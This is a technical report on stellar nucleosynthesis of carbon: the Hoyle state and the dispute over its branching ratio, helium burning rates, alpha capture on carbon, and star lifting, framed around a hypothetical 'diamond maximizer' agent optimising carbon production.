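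Nearly every Hoyle-state nucleus breaks up again into three alpha particles. About one in 2,400 instead loses its energy by radiation and becomes stable carbon. It usually emits a gamma ray of 3.21 MeV and then another of 4.44 MeV, though occasionally it emits an electron and a positron. The net release is 7.275 MeV after subtracting the 0.379 MeV that the alpha particles had to supply.

### How Hoyle predicted the state

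Salpeter's process could plausibly make carbon, but its calculated rate was too low. According to HyperPhysics' *Triple Alpha Process*, the astronomer Fred Hoyle concluded that carbon-12 must have a resonance near 7.7 MeV, since stars could not otherwise have made the carbon that astronomers observe. He proposed the resonance in 1953, when nuclear experiments had not established any such state.

Physicists found Hoyle's state the same year. *The radiative width of the Hoyle state from γ-ray spectroscopy* (Kibédi, Alshahrani and colleagues, 2020) summarises the evidence, which came from firing deuterons at nitrogen-14. That reaction produces carbon-12 and an alpha particle, which share the energy released. When the carbon nucleus keeps 7.65 MeV as internal excitation, the alpha particle comes out with less. The experimenters saw a separate group of slower alpha particles at about the energy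 Hoyle's state required.

This showed that the state existed, but not that three alpha particles could form it. A later experiment used the radioactive decay of another nucleus to produce carbon-12 in the Hoyle state. The experimenters then detected three alpha particles coming from the target, according to lecture notes from Michigan State University. Nuclear reactions can run in reverse, so a state that breaks up into three alpha particles can also form from them. The notes say this result removed the major obstacle to the theory that stars make the elements.

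### How fast helium burns

Hoyle-state nuclei form and break up so quickly that their number settles at an equilibrium, as with beryllium-8. Statistical physics gives that number directly:

$$n^* = 3^{3/2}\, n_\alpha^3 \left(\frac{h^2}{2\pi m_\alpha kT}\right)^{3} e^{-E/kT}$$

Here $n^*$ and $n_\alpha$ are the numbers of Hoyle-state nuclei and alpha particles per unit volume, $m_\alpha$ is the mass of an alpha particle, $T$ is the temperature, and $h$ and $k$ are Planck's and Boltzmann's constants. $E$ is the 0.379 MeV that the three particles must supply. The cube of $n_\alpha$ appears because three alpha particles have to meet.

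Temperature appears in both the bracket and the exponential. As the gas gets hotter, the bracket shrinks because three free particles then have many more ways to move than one combined nucleus, while the exponential grows because more particles have the energy they need. Dividing 0.379 MeV by Boltzmann's constant gives 4.4 billion kelvin, so the exponential is $e^{-4.4/T_9}$, where $T_9$ is the temperature in billions of kelvin. At 100 million kelvin, this factor is below 10⁻¹⁹.

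At that temperature and a density of 10,000 g/cm³, the formula gives one Hoyle-state nucleus at any moment in about 1.7 litres, or 17 tonnes, of helium. Each one lasts less than 10⁻¹⁶ seconds before another replaces it somewhere else. These nuclei form so often that about three billion of them become carbon every second in each cubic centimetre.

Astronomers usually write the result as a rate per gram. UCO/Lick gives

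$$\frac{dY_{12}}{dt} = \frac{\rho^2\, Y_\alpha^3\, \lambda}{6}, \qquad \lambda = 2.79\times10^{-8}\; T_9^{-3}\, e^{-4.396/T_9}$$

where $Y_{12}$ and $Y_\alpha$ are the moles of carbon and helium per gram, $\rho$ is in grams per cubic centimetre and time is in seconds. The 6 prevents the formula from counting the same three alpha particles once for each order in which they could be listed. Since $Y_\alpha$ is a quarter of the helium mass fraction, the rate is proportional to the square of the density and the cube of the helium fraction.

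Each reaction uses three alpha particles, so pure helium burning steadily at its initial rate would last for

$$t = \frac{32}{\rho^2 \lambda}$$

The times in the table were calculated for this report from that formula, for a density of 10,000 g/cm³. The last column gives the exponent $n = 4.396/T_9 - 3$, where the rate is proportional to $T^n$ near each temperature.

| Temperature (million K) | Burning time | Power of temperature |
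|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.5 billion years | 41 |
| 150 | 6,600 years | 26 |
| 200 | 10 years | 19 |
| 300 | 8 days | 12 |

Raising the temperature from 100 to 150 million kelvin shortens the burning time by a factor of about 680,000. Two other calculations support the coefficient of 2.79×10⁻⁸. Princeton's formula for the power from helium fusion, divided by 7.275 MeV per reaction, gives burning times of 4.8 billion years at 100 million kelvin and 8,200 years at 150 million. The equilibrium formula, combined with the rate at which Hoyle-state nuclei radiate, gives 4.6 billion and 6,600 years. All three calculations leave out screening, in which electrons between the nuclei weaken their repulsion and speed the reaction up somewhat.

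The burning rate depends on the cube of the helium fraction, so it falls steeply as the helium runs down. At constant density and temperature, half the helium is gone after 1.5 times the burning time in the table, but burning 90 per cent takes about 50 times the burning time. An agent that wanted nearly all of its helium converted would have to raise the temperature or density towards the end, or keep adding helium.

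Higher density also speeds up the burning, though less than heat does. Ten times the density cuts the burning time by a factor of 100, to 45 million years at 100 million kelvin. By UCO/Lick's formula, the rate peaks near 1.5 billion kelvin, where helium at 10,000 g/cm³ would burn in about 12 minutes, although other reactions would destroy much of the carbon at such temperatures.

The conditions that would suit an agent depend on these times. An agent that doesn't discount the future and has trillions of years could accept 100 million kelvin. An agent that discounts by one per cent a year, and has to give up its existing diamond while it waits, can accept a delay of at most 589 years. For that agent, the helium stage would take too long at 150 million kelvin but would be fast enough at 200 million.

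The hydrogen stage would then be the slower one. At 10,000 g/cm³ and 200 million kelvin, the proton–proton chain would still take tens of thousands of years, while helium fusion would take ten. For an agent free to choose its conditions, the weak interaction would be the harder limit, so the agent would have good reason to fuse its hydrogen through the carbon–nitrogen–oxygen cycle instead.

### The dispute over how often the Hoyle state survives

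The rate of carbon production depends on how quickly Hoyle-state nuclei radiate. Physicists express this as a radiative width, $\Gamma_\text{rad}$, an energy that is larger the faster the decay. Nobody can measure it directly, because breakup into alpha particles is so much more common. They calculate it as the product of three quantities that they can measure:

$$\Gamma_\text{rad} = \frac{\Gamma_\text{rad}}{\Gamma} \times \frac{\Gamma}{\Gamma_\pi} \times \Gamma_\pi$$

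$\Gamma$ is the total decay width, and $\Gamma_\pi$ is the width for the rare decays that emit an electron and a positron. The first factor is the radiative branching ratio, the fraction of Hoyle-state nuclei that become stable carbon. Eight experiments measured it between 1961 and 1976, and all but one roughly agreed. The accepted value became 4.16×10⁻⁴, the one in 2,400 given above.

Kibédi and colleagues challenged it in 2020. At a cyclotron in Oslo, they fired 10.7 MeV protons at a thin carbon foil. A proton that excites a carbon nucleus to the Hoyle state bounces off with less energy, so the group could count these nuclei from the scattered protons. They surrounded the foil with 26 sodium iodide detectors to pick up the two gamma rays. Out of 278 million Hoyle-state nuclei, they detected the proton and both gamma rays together in 217 cases.

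After correcting for the many gamma rays that missed the detectors, they found a branching ratio of 6.2×10⁻⁴, about 50 per cent above the accepted value. Their radiative width was 5.1×10⁻³ eV, 34 per cent above the accepted value. The width rose less than the branching ratio because they also used a newer measurement of the electron–positron decays, which lowered the width.

A result so far from the old value could mean that the older experiments shared a fault. Most of them counted the carbon nuclei that flew out of the target whole, which happens when a Hoyle-state nucleus radiates instead of breaking up into three alpha particles. Kibédi and colleagues pointed out that these experiments ran at high count rates without a magnet to sort the particles, which made it hard to rule out unrelated particles that happened to arrive together.

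Luo, Barbui and colleagues (*Radiative decay branching ratio of the Hoyle state*, 2023) repeated the method with a magnet and got the old answer. Dell'Aquila, Lombardo and colleagues (*Clarifying the Radiative Decay of the Hoyle State with Charged-Particle Spectroscopy*, 2024) also got the old answer, with almost no background in their count of surviving carbon. Rana, Pandit and colleagues (*Measurement of the Hoyle State Radiative Transition Width*, 2023) used both this method and the gamma-ray method, and their two results differed by less than one per cent, so the gamma-ray method didn't cause the disagreement either.

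The explanation came from Oslo. Paulsen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A saga on the γ-decay branching ratio of the Hoyle state*, included several people who had worked on the 2020 paper. They reanalysed its data and found three problems:

- The 2020 paper gave the detectors' efficiencies as absolute values when they were only relative ones.
- It counted 325 pairs of detectors. Either detector in a pair can catch either gamma ray, so the right number is 650.
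- Sodium iodide detectors blur the energy of a gamma ray. The analysis therefore accepted some events in which a gamma ray had left only part of its energy in the detector, but the efficiency it used covered only full-energy events. This made the branching ratio too high.

The 2020 group had also calculated the ratio by comparison with a well-understood state of silicon-28, which cancels out the first problem. This seemingly independent check gave the same high answer because, Paulsen and colleagues found, the blurring affected both calculations. With the corrections, the 2020 data gave 4.6×10⁻⁴, consistent with the accepted value. A new Oslo experiment with 30 sharper detectors recorded about 1,000 coincidences, nearly five times as many as in 2020, and its result was even closer to the accepted value.

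A 2021 result from a group led by Cardella remained much further from the accepted probability of gamma decay, at about 4.5 times that value. The group detected the surviving carbon and the gamma rays together, which should be cleaner than detecting either alone. They suggested that carbon-12 might have an undiscovered state just below the Hoyle state. Paulsen and colleagues searched the Oslo data for the separate proton peak that such a state would have produced and did not find it.

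Sakanashi, Kawabata and colleagues (2025), in *Precise measurement of the γ-decay probability of the Hoyle state*, then tried the combined approach in Romania. They fired alpha particles at carbon and counted only events in which they detected a scattered alpha particle, a recoiling carbon nucleus and a gamma ray within 30 billionths of a second. They used a continuous beam instead of a pulsed one to reduce accidental coincidences. They obtained the accepted value and suspect that Cardella's group had underestimated these coincidences.

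| Measurement | What the group detected | Branching ratio (×10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted value before 2020 | Both, in separate experiments | 4.16 ± 0.11 |
| Kibédi and colleagues | Gamma rays | 6.2 ± 0.6 |
| Paulsen and colleagues, reanalysis of the same data | Gamma rays | 4.6 ± 0.6 |
| Luo and colleagues | Surviving carbon | 4.0 ± 0.3 ± 0.16 |
| Rana and colleagues, average | Both, separately | 4.03 ± 0.21 |
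| Dell'Aquila and colleagues | Surviving carbon | 4.2 ± 0.6 |
| Paulsen and colleagues, new data | Gamma rays | 4.1 ± 0.4 |
| Sakanashi and colleagues | Both together | 4.07 ± 0.28 |

The second uncertainty in Luo and colleagues' result is systematic, meaning it comes from possible errors in the method rather than from the limited number of events.

The evidence for the old branching ratio is now strong, because different methods support it and the main conflicting result has a specific explanation. Gontcharov, Kudashov and colleagues (2026), in *Isochrone fitting of Galactic globular clusters*, combined the old and new measurements without the original 2020 figure and got (4.01 ± 0.19) × 10⁻⁴, or about one in 2,500. Another experiment is in progress. *Determination of the 12C Hoyle state E2 Radiative branching ratio using GODDESS* (Christie, 2026), presented at a conference in June 2026,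 announced a new gamma-ray measurement made at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, but the abstract gives no value.

The radiative width is less settled than the branching ratio. Gontcharov and colleagues calculate 3.29×10⁻³ eV, below the 3.81×10⁻³ eV that Paulsen and colleagues give as the recommended value. Most of the difference comes from the newer measurement of electron–positron decays, which Sakanashi and colleagues did not adopt. That measurement is now the largest source of uncertainty in the width. With the lower width, helium fuses about 11 per cent more slowly than in the standard stellar models that Gontcharov and colleagues started from.

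The dispute matters to astronomers because the triple-alpha rate affects how much carbon a star has left after some of it captures another alpha particle and becomes oxygen. It would hardly affect a diamond maximizer's schedule. Near 100 million kelvin, the rate is proportional to the 41st power of the temperature, so an agent could offset a 34 per cent error in the width by changing the temperature by 0.7 per cent.

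### The energy released per carbon atom

Here is the energy released in making one carbon-12 atom from twelve hydrogen atoms by the main branch of the proton–proton chain. The energy for the first step includes the gamma rays produced when the positron and an electron annihilate.

| Reaction | Times per carbon atom | Total energy (MeV) |
|---|---|---|
| Two protons to a deuteron | 6 | 8.7 |
| Deuteron and proton to helium-3 | 6 | 33.0 |
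| Two helium-3 nuclei to helium-4 | 3 | 38.6 |
| Three helium-4 nuclei to carbon-12 | 1 | 7.3 |
| **All reactions** | | **87.5** |

The masses give the same total, since the 0.0939 u that twelve hydrogen atoms lose in becoming carbon-12 is equivalent to 87.5 MeV. This is less than carbon-12's binding energy of 92 MeV because turning six hydrogen atoms into neutrons takes 4.7 MeV. Neutrinos carry off about 1.6 MeV of the 87.5, which leaves roughly 86 MeV as heat.

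An agent that started with helium would get only 7.3 MeV per carbon atom, but it would not need the weak interaction, because helium-4, like carbon-12, has equal numbers of protons and neutrons.

Bonding the atoms into diamond releases only about 7 eV per carbon atom. For a one-carat (0.2-gram) diamond, fusion would release about 39,000 kilowatt-hours and bonding about 3 watt-hours, less than it takes to charge a phone.

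## Stopping the reactions at carbon

Fusion does not naturally end at carbon. A carbon nucleus in hot helium can capture another alpha particle and become oxygen, which also releases energy, and further reactions lead towards iron. The binding energies show how far carbon is from the end:

| Nucleus | Binding energy (MeV) | Per proton or neutron (MeV) |
|---|---|---|
| Helium-4 | 28.3 | 7.07 |
| Carbon-12 | 92.2 | 7.68 |
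| Oxygen-16 | 127.6 | 7.98 |
| Iron-56 | 492.3 | 8.79 |

Turning carbon into iron would release about 13 MeV per carbon atom, nearly twice the 7.3 MeV released when three helium nuclei fused to make that atom. A diamond maximizer therefore has to stop fusion at carbon, when further reactions would still release energy.

It can do this because the later reactions are slow. Two carbon nuclei repel each other so strongly that they start to fuse only at 600 to 700 million kelvin, according to The Astrophysics Spectator's *Fusion of Carbon and Oxygen*. Oxygen can capture an alpha particle and become neon. *The 2025 Evaluation of Experimental Thermonuclear Reaction Rates (ETR25)* (Iliadis, Longland and colleagues, 2026) lists the energy released as 4.73 MeV. That reaction has no resonance to speed it up, and below about 400 million kelvin it is slower than alpha capture on carbon. At the temperatures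 that suit helium fusion, the new carbon would therefore be lost mainly by fusing with the helium around it.

### Alpha capture on carbon

The reaction is

$$^{12}\text{C} + {}^4\text{He} \rightarrow {}^{16}\text{O} + \gamma \qquad (+7.16\ \text{MeV})$$

Carbon survives in stars because oxygen-16 has no state like the Hoyle state at the right energy. The nearest state lies 0.045 MeV below the energy of a separate carbon nucleus and alpha particle. Colliding particles always have more energy than this state, so they can't match it, but it still makes the reaction somewhat more likely, as does a second state at slightly lower energy. The rate depends on how these contributions reinforce or cancel one another, and theory alone can't predict it accurately.

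Experiments can't measure it directly either. At 200 million kelvin, most of the reactions happen at collision energies near 300 keV, where the cross-section $\sigma$, the effective target area that a nucleus presents, is about 10⁻¹⁷ barns. (A barn is 10⁻²⁸ square metres.) Physicists measure the reaction at higher energies and extrapolate downwards, using the S factor:

$$S(E) = \sigma(E)\, E\, e^{2\pi\eta}$$

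The exponential, in which $\eta$ depends on the charges and speed of the nuclei, cancels most of the effect of their electrical repulsion. The remainder changes slowly with energy, so it is easier to extrapolate.

The standard analysis is *The 12C(α,γ)16O reaction and its implications for stellar helium burning*, by deBoer, Görres and colleagues (2017). They fitted decades of data together and found an S factor of 140 keV barns at 300 keV, with an uncertainty of 15 to 20 per cent. A 2015 analysis had claimed an uncertainty of only 4.5 per cent, but they thought this hard to defend because it appeared to leave out errors in the model itself. They considered the remaining obstacle to be that the experiments disagreed with one another by more than their stated errors.

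Recent work has not settled the value. Mukhamedzhanov (2026), in *Nuclear Constraints on 12C(α,γ)16O and Their Impact on Black-Hole Mass Predictions*, argues for 118 ± 17 keV barns without using any new measurement of the reaction. The strength of the two states just below the threshold comes from experiments in which a lithium-6 nucleus transfers an alpha particle to carbon. The result depends on how readily lithium-6 gives up the alpha particle. A newer calculation has raised that figure, which lowers the estimated contribution of the two states by about 30 per cent. At 200 million kelvin, his rate is 15 per cent below the one from deBoer and colleagues.

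Other recent work points the opposite way. *Nucleosynthesis of Pop III and Fe-enriched Pop II Pair-Instability Supernovae* (2026) calls about 170 keV barns a widely used value and mentions a recent high-precision measurement consistent with 165. Mukhamedzhanov considers even 170 hard to reconcile with the nuclear data. Estimates from astronomy vary more. *Preliminary Constraints on 12C(alpha,gamma)16O from White Dwarf Seismology* inferred 290 keV barns from the vibrations of a white dwarf, the dense remnant of a star. Some studies of black-hole masses also favour high values, because a star with little carbon left after helium burning is more likely to suffer explosions that limit the mass of the black hole it can form. Mukhamedzhanov replies that nobody observes this limit directly and that estimates of it depend on assumptions about how the black holes formed.

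New experiments may narrow the range. *Quantifying alpha clustering in the ground states of 16-O and 20-Ne* (2025) reports an experiment in which physicists fired neon-20 at carbon-12. The neon passed an alpha particle to the carbon, leaving two oxygen nuclei, and the physicists used the result to set upper and lower bounds on the S factor. Physicists can also measure under a mountain, where rock blocks most of the cosmic rays that would otherwise swamp a rare signal. *Nuclear Physics Midterm Plan at LNGS* (Buompane, Cavanna and colleagues, 2025) describes a 3.5-million-volt accelerator at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy that can supply beams of helium and carbon.

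For now, anything from about 120 to 170 keV barns seems defensible. The calculations below use the 140 of deBoer and colleagues.

### When carbon stops growing

While helium burns, one reaction makes carbon and another destroys it. With $Y_\alpha$ and $Y_{12}$ again for the moles of helium and carbon per gram,

$$\frac{dY_{12}}{dt} = a\,Y_\alpha^3 - b\,Y_\alpha Y_{12}$$

$$\frac{dY_\alpha}{dt} = -3a\,Y_\alpha^3 - b\,Y_\alpha Y_{12}$$

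The first equation is the one deBoer and colleagues give, in shorter notation. The second counts the helium used: three nuclei for each carbon nucleus made and one for each destroyed. Both leave out the slow conversion of oxygen to neon. The coefficients are

$$a = \frac{\rho^2 \lambda_{3\alpha}}{6}, \qquad b = \rho\,\lambda_{\alpha\text{C}}$$

where $\lambda_{3\alpha}$ is the triple-alpha coefficient from the previous section and $\lambda_{\alpha\text{C}}$ is the corresponding coefficient for alpha capture on carbon. Carbon stops growing when the two terms in the first equation are equal:

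$$Y_{12} = \frac{a}{b}\,Y_\alpha^2, \qquad \frac{a}{b} = \frac{\rho\,\lambda_{3\alpha}}{6\,\lambda_{\alpha\text{C}}}$$

Below this level carbon accumulates, and above it carbon turns into oxygen faster than new carbon forms. The level is proportional to the square of the helium abundance, so it falls to a quarter of its starting value when half the helium is gone, and to one hundredth when nine-tenths is gone. Eventually the level drops below the amount of carbon present, and the remaining helium then destroys more carbon than it makes.

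The ratio $a/b$ is proportional to density, because making carbon takes three alpha particles and destroying it takes only one. Compressing the gas to ten times the density makes the reaction that produces carbon 100 times as fast, but the one that destroys it only ten times as fast.

Take pure helium at 200 million kelvin and 1,000 g/cm³, roughly the conditions in the core of a massive star. The triple-alpha coefficient is 9.9×10⁻¹⁶ and deBoer and colleagues give 6.64×10⁻¹⁵ for the capture, in the usual units of centimetres, grams, moles and seconds. This makes $a/b$ about 25. In terms of the mass fractions $X_{12}$ and $X_\alpha$, carbon stops growing when

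$$X_{12} = 18.7\,X_\alpha^2$$

At the start $X_\alpha$ is 1 and the right-hand side is far above any value carbon could reach, so carbon builds up almost without loss. In a numerical solution of the two equations, carbon peaks at 66 per cent of the mass, with 19 per cent helium and 15 per cent oxygen. If the reactions continue until the helium runs out, carbon falls to 41 per cent and the other 59 per cent is oxygen.

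The table repeats this calculation, which is this report's own, for other densities at the same temperature.

| Density (g/cm³) | Highest carbon share | Helium left at that point | Carbon share once the helium is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35% | 43% | almost none |
| 1,000 | 66% | 19% | 41% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 7% | 77% |
| 100,000 | 95% | 2% | 92% |

The uncertain S factor matters less than density. At 1,000 g/cm³, Mukhamedzhanov's rate would leave 44 per cent carbon at the end, and an S factor of 165 keV barns would leave about 37 per cent. The peak would differ by only about four percentage points.

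Real stars leave less carbon than the table suggests. In the models of deBoer and colleagues, a star of three times the Sun's mass ends helium burning with 34 per cent carbon at its centre. This falls to 25 per cent at 15 times the Sun's mass and 20 per cent at 25 times, because heavier stars burn helium at lower density. Convection can also bring fresh helium into the core late in the process, when carbon is most likely to react with it.

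The proportion of carbon also depends on temperature. The Astrophysics Spectator's *The Helium Fusion Simulator*, an interactive model with its density fixed near 100,000 g/cm³, produces mainly oxygen at 100 million kelvin and mainly carbon at 350 million. The formulas above agree, but they also show that $a/b$ peaks near 250 million kelvin and is lower at 300 million. At 100 million kelvin and 10,000 g/cm³, carbon could never exceed 24 per cent of the mass. An agent willing to burn helium slowly at that temperature would still end up with mostly oxygen unless it kept removing the carbon.

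### Stopping early

A carbon maker should stop well before the peak. At 200 million kelvin and 1,000 g/cm³, carbon makes up 96 per cent of the product when half the helium has burned, and 99.6 per cent when only a tenth has burned. The agent could stop at a tenth, take out the carbon and the trace of oxygen, and put the remaining helium back with a fresh supply. Doing this continuously would keep the helium fraction high and the carbon fraction low, so nearly all the helium would eventually become carbon.

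Stopping early also saves time, because helium burns fastest when there is most of it. Under these conditions, the first tenth of the helium burns in about 120 years, while carbon takes about 12,000 years to reach its peak. By removing the carbon each time a tenth of the helium has burned, the agent would produce carbon about 15 times as fast, on average, as by waiting for the peak. But it would have to handle ten kilograms of material for each kilogram of carbon, and separate the carbon from helium that was recently at 200 million kelvin.

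Higher density reduces the need for sorting. At 100,000 g/cm³ the agent could burn all the helium in one go and lose only 8 per cent of the mass to oxygen. Whether it would prefer better compression or better sorting depends on the resources each would require, and nobody has designed equipment for either on this scale.

### If the Hoyle state had a different energy

The balance between carbon and oxygen also depends on the energy of the Hoyle state. In *Sensitivity of Carbon and Oxygen Yields to the Triple-Alpha Resonance*, Huang, Adams and Grohs ran about 2,400 simulations of stars with 15 to 40 times the Sun's mass, raising or lowering the state's energy while keeping the rest of nuclear physics unchanged. They wanted to know whether universes with slightly different laws could still make the elements of life.

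Lowering the Hoyle state gave more carbon and less oxygen, with equal amounts of the two when it was about 35 keV lower. Raising it gave less carbon, because a star with a higher Hoyle state has to become hotter before helium fusion can support it against gravity, and the extra heat speeds up the capture that turns carbon into oxygen. Stars that began with very few heavy elements still made some carbon until the state was about 500 keV higher. Stars with the Sun's composition stopped adding to their original carbon after a rise of roughly 160 keV. The state could fall by about 300 keV before stars became unstable.

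Nobody can adjust the Hoyle state, but compressing the helium can have a similar effect on the ratio $a/b$. At 200 million kelvin, lowering the state's energy by 35 keV would multiply the triple-alpha rate, and so the ratio, by 7.6. Compressing the helium to 7.6 times its density would raise the ratio by the same factor. Stars have little freedom to do this because gravity ties their central temperature to their density. An agent that could confine helium some other way could choose temperature and density separately.

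### Carbon in hot hydrogen

Hydrogen destroys carbon by a different route. In the carbon–nitrogen–oxygen cycle, a carbon nucleus picks up four protons one at a time and finally ejects them as a helium nucleus:

1. Carbon-12 captures a proton and becomes nitrogen-13, which decays to carbon-13.
2. Carbon-13 captures a proton and becomes nitrogen-14.
3. Nitrogen-14 captures a proton and becomes oxygen-15, which decays to nitrogen-15.
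4. Nitrogen-15 captures a proton and splits into carbon-12 and helium-4.

The cycle returns the carbon at the end, so carbon acts as a catalyst. The weak interaction still has to turn protons into neutrons, but this happens when nitrogen-13 and oxygen-15 decay, with half-lives of about ten minutes and two minutes. The cycle can therefore be much faster than the proton–proton chain, where a proton has to become a neutron during a collision.

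The third step is the slowest, because nitrogen, with seven protons to carbon's six, repels an incoming proton more strongly. Nuclei spend most of each cycle at this step, so nearly all the original carbon has become nitrogen-14 by the time the hydrogen runs out. The first step is comparatively well understood. Tursunov and Turakulov (2025) calculate an S factor of 1.44 keV barns for it at solar energies in *Astrophysical S factor and reaction rate of the direct 12C(p,γ)13N capture process*, close to the 1.48 and 1.53 that two other groups obtained.

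When helium burning begins, nitrogen left in the gas captures alpha particles and becomes oxygen-18 and then neon-22, rather than turning back into carbon. So the agent should take the existing carbon out before it burns the hydrogen. For the Sun, that carbon is only about one part in 360 of the eventual total, but an agent that discounts the future would value that part most.

The agent would also want a very small amount of carbon or nitrogen in the hydrogen as a catalyst. If every proton capture were instantaneous, each cycle would still take about 17 minutes on average because of its two decays. One nucleus could then complete about three million cycles in a century, making enough helium for a million carbon nuclei. Afterwards the agent could separate the nitrogen-14 from the helium and reuse it for the next batch, since the cycle can also start from nitrogen.

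### Getting carbon back from oxygen

A gamma ray with at least 7.16 MeV can split an oxygen-16 nucleus into carbon-12 and an alpha particle, reversing the capture. Splitting three oxygen nuclei would give three carbon nuclei, and the three alpha particles could then fuse into a fourth. Making all four requires 14.2 MeV, after subtracting the energy released by that fusion.

Fusing hydrogen into carbon could easily supply the energy needed to recover carbon from oxygen and iron. Each hydrogen atom that ends up in carbon releases about 7.2 MeV of usable heat, almost exactly the energy needed to split one oxygen nucleus. The Sun formed with about 1,800 hydrogen atoms for every oxygen atom, so the agent could waste more than 99.9 per cent of the energy and still split all the oxygen. Iron requires more energy, about 13 MeV for each carbon atom recovered, but it is much rarer than hydrogen.

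The main difficulty is delivering energy to the oxygen nuclei without also breaking up the carbon. Heating the oxygen until its own gamma rays break it up would not work well, because carbon-12 breaks into three alpha particles at 7.27 MeV, only 0.11 MeV above the threshold for oxygen. Gamma rays tuned between the two thresholds would spare the carbon but would rarely break up the oxygen, because the fragments would have too little energy to tunnel easily through the electrical barrier between them. A workable method would probably have to use more energetic gamma rays on pure oxygen and remove the carbon quickly. No published design for this seems to exist.

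The gain would also be small, since the Sun's original oxygen would add less than one per cent to the final carbon supply. An agent that had burned all its helium at 1,000 g/cm³ would have far more oxygen to recover, but it could have avoided making most of that oxygen by stopping sooner.

### Which isotopes the agent gets

Helium fusion makes carbon-12, and the carbon–nitrogen–oxygen cycle makes some carbon-13. Both are stable, but in hot helium carbon-13 captures an alpha particle and becomes oxygen-16 and a neutron. *S factor of 13C(α,n)16O at low energies in cluster effective field theory* (Ando, 2026) fits recent underground measurements of this reaction and extrapolates them to the energies found in stars. The main uncertainty comes from one state of oxygen-17 near the energy at which the nucleus breaks apart.

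The neutrons can also turn nitrogen-14 into carbon-14 by knocking out a proton. Carbon-14 counts as carbon, but its half-life is only about 5,700 years. On average, a carbon-14 atom adds some 8,200 years to the diamond count before it decays into nitrogen. In a diamond that lasted a trillion years, a carbon-12 atom would add 120 million times as much.

When a carbon-14 atom inside a crystal decays to nitrogen, the agent loses five atoms from its total instead of one, because each of the atom's four neighbours is left with at most three carbon neighbours, one too few to count. This hardly matters in natural carbon, where only about one atom in a trillion is carbon-14, but carbon made where neutrons and nitrogen were both present could contain much more. To prevent these losses, the agent could keep nitrogen out of the helium, or store the carbon before making crystals from it. After 57,000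 years, only a thousandth of the carbon-14 would remain, and the agent could then remove the nitrogen chemically.

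## Where the fusion could be done: existing stars, dismantled stars and reactors

Many stars fuse helium into carbon on their own, so a diamond maximizer could wait and collect the carbon. It could also take stars apart and fuse their matter elsewhere, either in new bodies held together by gravity or in reactors. The Sun is the example for all three routes.

### Leaving stars alone

Whether a star makes carbon depends on its mass. An object below about 0.08 solar masses cannot sustain hydrogen fusion and becomes a brown dwarf. A heavier one builds a helium core as it burns its hydrogen. The helium fuses into carbon only once the core reaches about 0.5 solar masses and 100 million kelvin, according to Bressan and Shepherd (2024), in *Evolution and final fates of low- and intermediate-mass stars*. Stars that begin with less than about half the Sun's mass never make carbon.

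These small stars, the red dwarfs, are by far the most common kind, and they burn very slowly. *The Thermal Pulses of Very-Low-Mass Stars* (2013) gives about 100 billion years of hydrogen burning for a star of 0.4 solar masses and more than a trillion for one of 0.15. According to *A Dying Universe* (Adams and Laughlin, 1996), convection stirs nearly the whole star below about 0.25 solar masses, so almost all of its hydrogen eventually reaches the centre and burns. A star of 0.08 solar masses is 90 per cent helium after some 11 trillion years, then contracts, cools and becomes a helium white dwarf. An agent that waited for red dwarfs to fuse their hydrogen would get helium but no new carbon.

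Stars between about half and eight solar masses do burn their helium, but they end as white dwarfs of carbon and oxygen, with more oxygen than a carbon maker would want. *MESA Isochrones and Stellar Tracks (MIST) III. The White Dwarf Cooling Sequence* (Bauer, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) reports models in which oxygen makes up 55 to 75 per cent of the mass at the centre, with somewhat less in heavier white dwarfs, and nearly all the rest is carbon. The range is uncertain because it depends on the disputed rate of alpha capture on carbon and on how the core mixes while helium burns. White dwarfs above about 1.05 solar masses are mostly oxygen and neon, because their stars had begun to burn the carbon.

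Much of the original star's mass does not end up in the white dwarf. Late in life a star swells into a giant and sheds its outer layers, which are mostly hydrogen. A star of seven solar masses leaves a remnant of about 1.2 solar masses. In a simulation from *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (Harry, 2026), the Sun becomes a white dwarf of 0.54 solar masses about 7.8 billion years from now. The other 0.46 solar masses drift into space. This material is roughly 70 per cent hydrogen and contains over 40 per cent of the hydrogen the Sun formed with.

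If Bauer and colleagues' proportions for the center held throughout the Sun's remnant, it would contain 0.14 to 0.24 solar masses of carbon. That is 45 to 80 times what the Sun has now, but at most a quarter of what full conversion would yield.

The carbon would also be hard to collect. *Supernova Remnants as a Probe of Dust Grains in the Interstellar Medium* (2010) describes a typical white dwarf as 0.6 to 0.7 solar masses in a ball about 6,000 km in radius. Lifting a kilogram off such a body and out of its gravity takes

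$$\frac{GM}{R} \approx 1.3\times10^{13}\ \text{J}$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ the mass and $R$ the radius. White dwarfs at the lighter end of the range are somewhat larger than 6,000 km, so 10¹³ J is a fair round figure. It falls further as the agent removes material, because a white dwarf expands as it gets lighter.

Fusing helium into a kilogram of carbon releases about 6×10¹³ J, several times the energy needed to lift that carbon off a white dwarf. But the star radiated that energy away long before the agent arrived. Bauer and colleagues find that a white dwarf of ordinary mass keeps about a hundredth of its mass as helium and a ten-thousandth as hydrogen. Burning both would supply well under 10¹² J for each kilogram of white dwarf, so the agent would need fuel from elsewhere. Brown dwarfs could supply it, because most of their hydrogen is unburned. Adams and Laughlin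 estimate that once normal star formation has ended, white dwarfs will make up 88 per cent of the mass in stellar remnants and brown dwarfs about 10 per cent. At perfect efficiency, fusing a kilogram of hydrogen into carbon would release enough energy to lift more than 50 kg of white dwarf. With still more fuel, the agent could convert the white dwarf's oxygen back into carbon, which would take nearly 3×10¹³ J per kilogram.

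### Taking the Sun apart

An agent that wanted to keep the hydrogen would have to remove it before the Sun became a giant. This proposed form of engineering is called star lifting. *Lazarus Stars* (Scoggins and Kipping, 2022) traces it to a 1985 proposal by David Criswell. Later researchers have mostly studied it as a way to keep the Earth habitable. A lighter star burns more slowly, so removing mass could cancel out the gradual brightening that will otherwise overheat the planet.

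Several methods of removing gas from the Sun have been proposed. Harry describes a swarm of mirrors in orbit around the Sun that focus its light on a small patch of the surface until the gas there is hot enough to escape. Gregory Matloff proposed using a laser to strengthen the solar wind. In his most cautious scenario, the Sun loses about 3 per cent of its mass in 600 million years. Nobody has tested either method.

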